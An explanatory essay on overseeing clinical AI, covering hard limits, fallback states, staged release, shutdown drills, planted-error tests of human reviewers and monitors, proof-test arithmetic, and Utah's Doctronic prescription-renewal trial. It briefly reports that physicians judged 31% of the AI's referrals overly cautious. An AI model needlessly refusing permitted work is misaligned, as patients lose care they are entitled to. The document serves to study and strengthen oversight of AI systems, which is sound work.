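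A separate device should enforce hard limits on what an AI can do, as when a simple checker is paired with a complex controller. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using conventional systems to restrict an AI's inputs and outputs, so that safety depends less on the AI. Boeing added similar limits to MCAS after the two 737 MAX crashes. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Limits also block some correct actions. If 1 in 200 patients needs more insulin than a pump allows, a hospital that uses the pump to treat 2,000 patients a year needs a safe way to raise the limit for about ten of them.

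When the model fails or operates outside its intended range, the system needs a safe state to fall back to. For the pump, this could be a cautious rate that a doctor has set in advance. Somebody has to keep that rate up to date, because a rate that suits the patient now may be dangerous a few days later. Designers should also test the fallback in the situations that trigger it, because it may be unsafe in some of them. For example, Cruise's car pulled over after its collision, as intended, while a pedestrian was underneath it.

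Reversible actions give people more time to catch mistakes. A coding agent can move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. Insulin can't be removed from a patient, but the pump can limit how fast the rate changes. If the model may raise the rate by at most 10% an hour, going from 1 unit per hour to 10 would take about 24 hours, and hourly blood tests would very probably reveal the problem first. But a patient who suddenly needs much more insulin would also have to wait, unless a doctor stepped in.

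Staged release, in which a new version goes to a few pumps first, limits how many patients a flaw can reach. It is less effective at finding rare flaws. If a flaw affects each pump independently on 1 day in 1,000, running ten pumps for 30 days has only a 26% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 pump-days. If a rare condition triggers the flaw in every pump at once, 1,000 pumps would reveal it no sooner than ten. But with ten pumps, only ten patients would get the wrong dose, and the staff could probably treat them all.

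Finally, people must be able to shut the system down within the time to intervene. The hospital can measure this by simulating a fault at three in the morning and timing how long staff take to stop the pump and give glucose, which is needed because insulin already in the body keeps working. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes and made the losses worse, so a shutdown procedure should be simple enough to follow without first diagnosing the fault. An automatic cut-off is faster, but it will sometimes interrupt treatment when there is no fault.

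### When a human supervisor adds nothing

A person watching an acting AI adds no protection if harm comes before they can respond, if their only evidence is the AI's own output, if they can't stop the AI, or if they catch only the errors that a hard limit would have stopped. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, people refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

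A supervisor can also become complacent, like the safety driver in Tempe. Watching the pumps around the clock would take about five full-time staff, and the hospital might prevent more overdoses by spending the money on a second glucose sensor for each patient. To find out, the hospital can simulate faults without warning and count those that the supervisor stops in time but the other safeguards would have missed. Even if there are almost none, someone still has to be on call to treat patients when the system shuts itself down.

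### Checking the people who check the advice

With an advising AI, the hospital mostly needs to know whether its doctors are reviewing the advice or just approving it.

Recording the doctor's own choice of dose before the AI's recommendation appears is the most direct way to see what the advice changes. The evidence that it leads to better decisions is weak. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did about as well whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Recording is therefore mainly useful as a measurement, and a hospital doesn't need to do it for every dose. If a ward gets 200 recommendations a day and doctors first work out their own dose for a random ten, at two minutes each, this takes 20 minutes a day.

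Doctors also need evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the original blood result or a new measurement of the patient's weight. Staff at the Pennsylvania child-abuse hotline had such evidence, and they were less likely to follow the risk tool when its score was wrong. Collecting this evidence takes staff time, so a hospital could reweigh patients only when the dose is unusually large.

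The evidence on whether more time improves review is mixed. Nobody can read a chart in 1.2 seconds, but the pathology experts gave up correct answers just as often without a countdown as with one. A hospital could time how long a careful doctor takes to open the chart and repeat the calculation, and treat any much faster approval as unreviewed. It would then need enough doctors to review every case at that pace, which may cancel the savings that justified buying the model.

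None of these measures shows how often doctors accept wrong advice, so the hospital has to plant some and record the response. Airport security services test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. In a hospital, planted wrong doses are safest in a simulator or on old cases, because one that reached a real patient could kill. If doctors accept 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of *a* is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. That is imprecise but enough to distinguish a working review from a formality. Planting too many errors would make doctors more suspicious than usual and the estimate too low.

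### Why override rates mislead

Hospitals often look at how frequently doctors override a model, because the software records it automatically. Here are two wards that each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 15 | 1 |
| Correct ones rejected | 35 | 49 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 5 | 19 |

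Doctors in both wards override 5% of the AI system's recommendations. Ward A's doctors catch three quarters of the errors, while ward B's catch no more than they would by rejecting 50 recommendations at random.

The override rate also changes when the model is updated. If a new version makes only 5 errors in 1,000, careful doctors will override it less, and a manager could mistake this for complacency. Setting a target for the rate would make matters worse, since doctors could meet it by rejecting good advice.

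The hospital needs to measure what share of wrong advice doctors reject and what share of correct advice they reject. For both, it has to know which advice was wrong. It can plant errors itself or have a pharmacist recalculate a random sample. Outcomes are a less reliable guide because people often see only the results of the choice they made. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

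### Looking for what a monitor missed

A monitor leaves no record of the errors it misses, so someone has to look for them. The simplest method is to send it dangerous orders for an imaginary patient. If it flags 90 out of 100, its detection rate for orders like these is probably between 82% and 95%. Software can run such tests automatically and cheaply, but somebody has to keep inventing new cases, because a fixed test set only shows whether the monitor still catches the errors the test's designers thought of.

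Checking a random sample of the orders a monitor passed can reveal errors nobody thought of, but only if errors are fairly common. In Penda's clinics, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits that AI Consult had marked green, so a sample of ten such visits would almost certainly include one. In the earlier example of 100,000 insulin orders, only about 1 in 9,500 unflagged orders was dangerous, so a pharmacist would have to recheck about 28,500 for a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one. Sampling mainly from the riskiest orders, such as large doses for patients with poor kidney function, would be more efficient.

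An alarm budget is a limit on how many alarms a person should have to handle. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarms in industrial plants, treats an average of about one every ten minutes as acceptable for an operator in normal running, and a doctor with other work to do can handle fewer. To stay within the budget, the hospital has to accept that the monitor will miss more dangerous orders. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of dangerous orders but sounds so often that doctors act on only half of its real alarms, so they correct 45% of the errors. If a stricter threshold lowers detection to 75% but doctors then act on 80% of the real alarms, they correct 60%. It is uncertain whether doctors would respond this well, but in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms nearly doubled the time people took to respond to a real fault.

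The hospital also needs a plan for when the monitor is down. Otherwise, staff who rely on it will assume that an order without an alert has passed its check. In Kenya, for example, AI Consult's alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. The screen could show when the monitor last checked an order and display a warning if that was more than a few minutes ago. During an outage, pharmacists could check every insulin order by hand and leave lower-risk drugs until later. This works only if the hospital can call in enough pharmacists who still know how to check orders by hand.

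### The arithmetic of proof tests

Chemical plants have long had safeguards that fail silently. An emergency valve can seize up, and nobody will know until the plant needs it. Engineers therefore operate the valve on a schedule, which they call a proof test, and estimate the average share of time for which it is out of action:

average unavailability ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ (lambda) is the rate of silent failures and T is the time between tests. The probability of a failure between two tests is about λ × T. The failure is equally likely at any point between them, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval.

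Suppose faults like the software update that stopped the insulin monitor from reading ".5" happen once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 per year. With a test every month, T is 1/12 of a year:

0.5 × (1/12) / 2 ≈ 0.021

The monitor would be out of action about 2% of the time, or roughly eight days a year. If doctors write six dangerous orders a year, one of them would coincide with an outage about once every eight years. With a single test each year, the formula gives 25%, and more than one dangerous order a year would go unchecked. (The exact figure is 21%, because the approximation is accurate only when λ × T is small.)

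The formula assumes that failures occur at random, that staff repair them at once, and that a test finds any failure. The last assumption is the least realistic for AI, whose failures are often systematic, meaning that the same input produces the same error every time. A planted order for "10 units" would not reveal that the monitor can't read ".5". Suppose the monthly test can detect 80% of faults, and the other 20% last until a full review every two years:

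0.4 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.1 × 2 / 2 ≈ 0.12

The monitor is now unreliable for some orders about 12% of the time. Daily testing would only lower this to 10%, but better test cases could lower it much further.

Systematic faults also tend to arrive with updates, so testing after every update is more useful than testing on the first of the month. Other faults are present from installation, and a failure rate can't describe those. The hospital would also have to guess λ. In 2024 CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. The formula is still useful for choosing how often to test, but not for proving that a monitor is safe. It also leaves out ordinary misses. A monitor that misses a tenth of dangerous orders when working normally will miss about 12% overall with monthly tests, and about four fifths of those misses will happen while it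 is working normally.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, an AI made by Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah, with physicians checking its decisions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the label on their medicine, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The AI also looks up which drugs pharmacies have dispensed to the patient. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers the request to a physician.

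The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). They give the AI a narrow operating range of 192 listed drugs, exclude controlled substances, and prohibit it from starting a treatment or changing a dose. Pharmacists and patients can also ask for a physician. The agreement sets out a staged release:

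| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Advising |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Acting |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Acting |

The state has since changed the first threshold. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of mostly blood-pressure tablets would be poor evidence about blood thinners. But 250 is still such a small number that, even if physicians found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level.

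#### Results so far

In May, the state published results for the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Seven months after launch, the trial was still in phase one.

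Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither physician would approve. In phase two, those 22 would go to the pharmacy before any physician had seen them. Most would probably do little harm. About three months into the trial, the office published an update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in disputed cases "minor-to-moderate" or lower, but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

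An agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same weakness. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and if they saw the AI's recommendation first, it may have influenced them. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about the AI's judgement, since no system could agree fully with physicians who disagree among themselves. But the reviewers relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and both physicians could all approve the same unsafe renewal.

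The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should help with the first problem. Planting errors would help with both. Doctronic could add fictional patients to the queue, including one whose hospital had stopped the drug the week before, and count how often physicians approve renewals known to be wrong. The benchmarks in the agreement include rates of agreement, completion and referral, but none measures this.

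#### The missing medical record

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered whether to require the AI to consult a patient's full medical record. A pharmacy record lists the drugs a patient collected, but it may not show a recent blood test, an allergic reaction, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that this information matters most for long-term illness, which the trial treats. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring them to. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of them. The office also argued that pharmacists and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with limited information.

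That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than ordinary care, but less helpful for deciding whether physicians' reviews would catch its errors. The office also relied on the drug list, which it said excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum, it proposed requiring recent laboratory results for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and some blood thinners, all of which were on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the state has done so.

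Refusing a renewal can also cause harm, for example if a patient runs out of heart medicine. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. So the fallback has to be a physician who answers quickly. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, which would cover most patients if the AI were down.

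#### The move to phase two

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April called for the trial's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a physician was reviewing every refill, which answers the objection to phase one but not to later phases. The American College of Physicians opposes moving to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe, and the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

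In phase two, a physician who reads every renewal within a day or so could stop most errors after the patient has taken a few tablets. In phase three, at least nine out of ten wrong renewals would never reach a reviewer, and when a monthly review did catch one, the patient might already have finished a 30-day supply. Such a small sample can show whether the error rate is rising, but it protects very few patients. That may be acceptable for eye drops or antihistamines, but for blood thinners, the state's proposed screening questions and compulsory physician visits would protect patients better than a 10% sample.

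### When to reassess a system

Utah's trial announces its change of role in advance. Most changes are less visible, so an organisation should decide beforehand which events will trigger a new assessment:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Approval becomes automatic or happens afterwards | The pump starts accepting recommendations at night | Assess the model as an acting AI |
| Reviewers stop catching errors | Doctors refuse 30% of planted doses, down from 60% | Fix the review, or add limits as for an acting AI |
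| The model, its threshold or its data changes | The supplier retrains the model | Repeat the planted tests before release |
| The system gets new users or tasks | A model tested on adults moves to the children's ward | Test it there first |
| Another safeguard weakens | Nurses test glucose every four hours instead of every hour | Recalculate the time to intervene |

Some of these changes look like improvements. After physicians judged many of the AI's referrals overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would save physicians' time, but the 91% agreement rate describes the system before tuning. The newly approved cases would also be those the AI had been least sure about, where errors are probably more common.

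Moving a working system to a new place can also increase its hazard in a way that is easy to miss. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a camera system that detects fires in an ordinary building at a nuclear plant. Someone may want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions differ and a missed fire matters much more. The software would be identical, so an organisation that reassesses only after software updates would overlook the change.

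Approvals can widen in the same way. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello warns that one approved use of AI quickly leads to many more than people had envisioned. In autumn 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI made by Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes on its own for the next 500, and physicians review its decisions daily. The drugs are low-risk, but choosing a treatment is a different task from continuing one, so Doctronic's results are little help in judging whether Nolla's AI is safe.

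A full reassessment after every small update would be too expensive, but a hospital could afford to repeat the planted tests each time and save the full review for changes in role, patients or safeguards. Making role changes public also helps. Utah's AI office, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, expects companies to publish a trial's current phase and the date of each phase change.

Someone must also be able to take authority back from the system. For trials like Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. The event pauses autonomous prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This will work only if the company still has enough physicians available, so it has to keep paying reviewers while the system prescribes autonomously.
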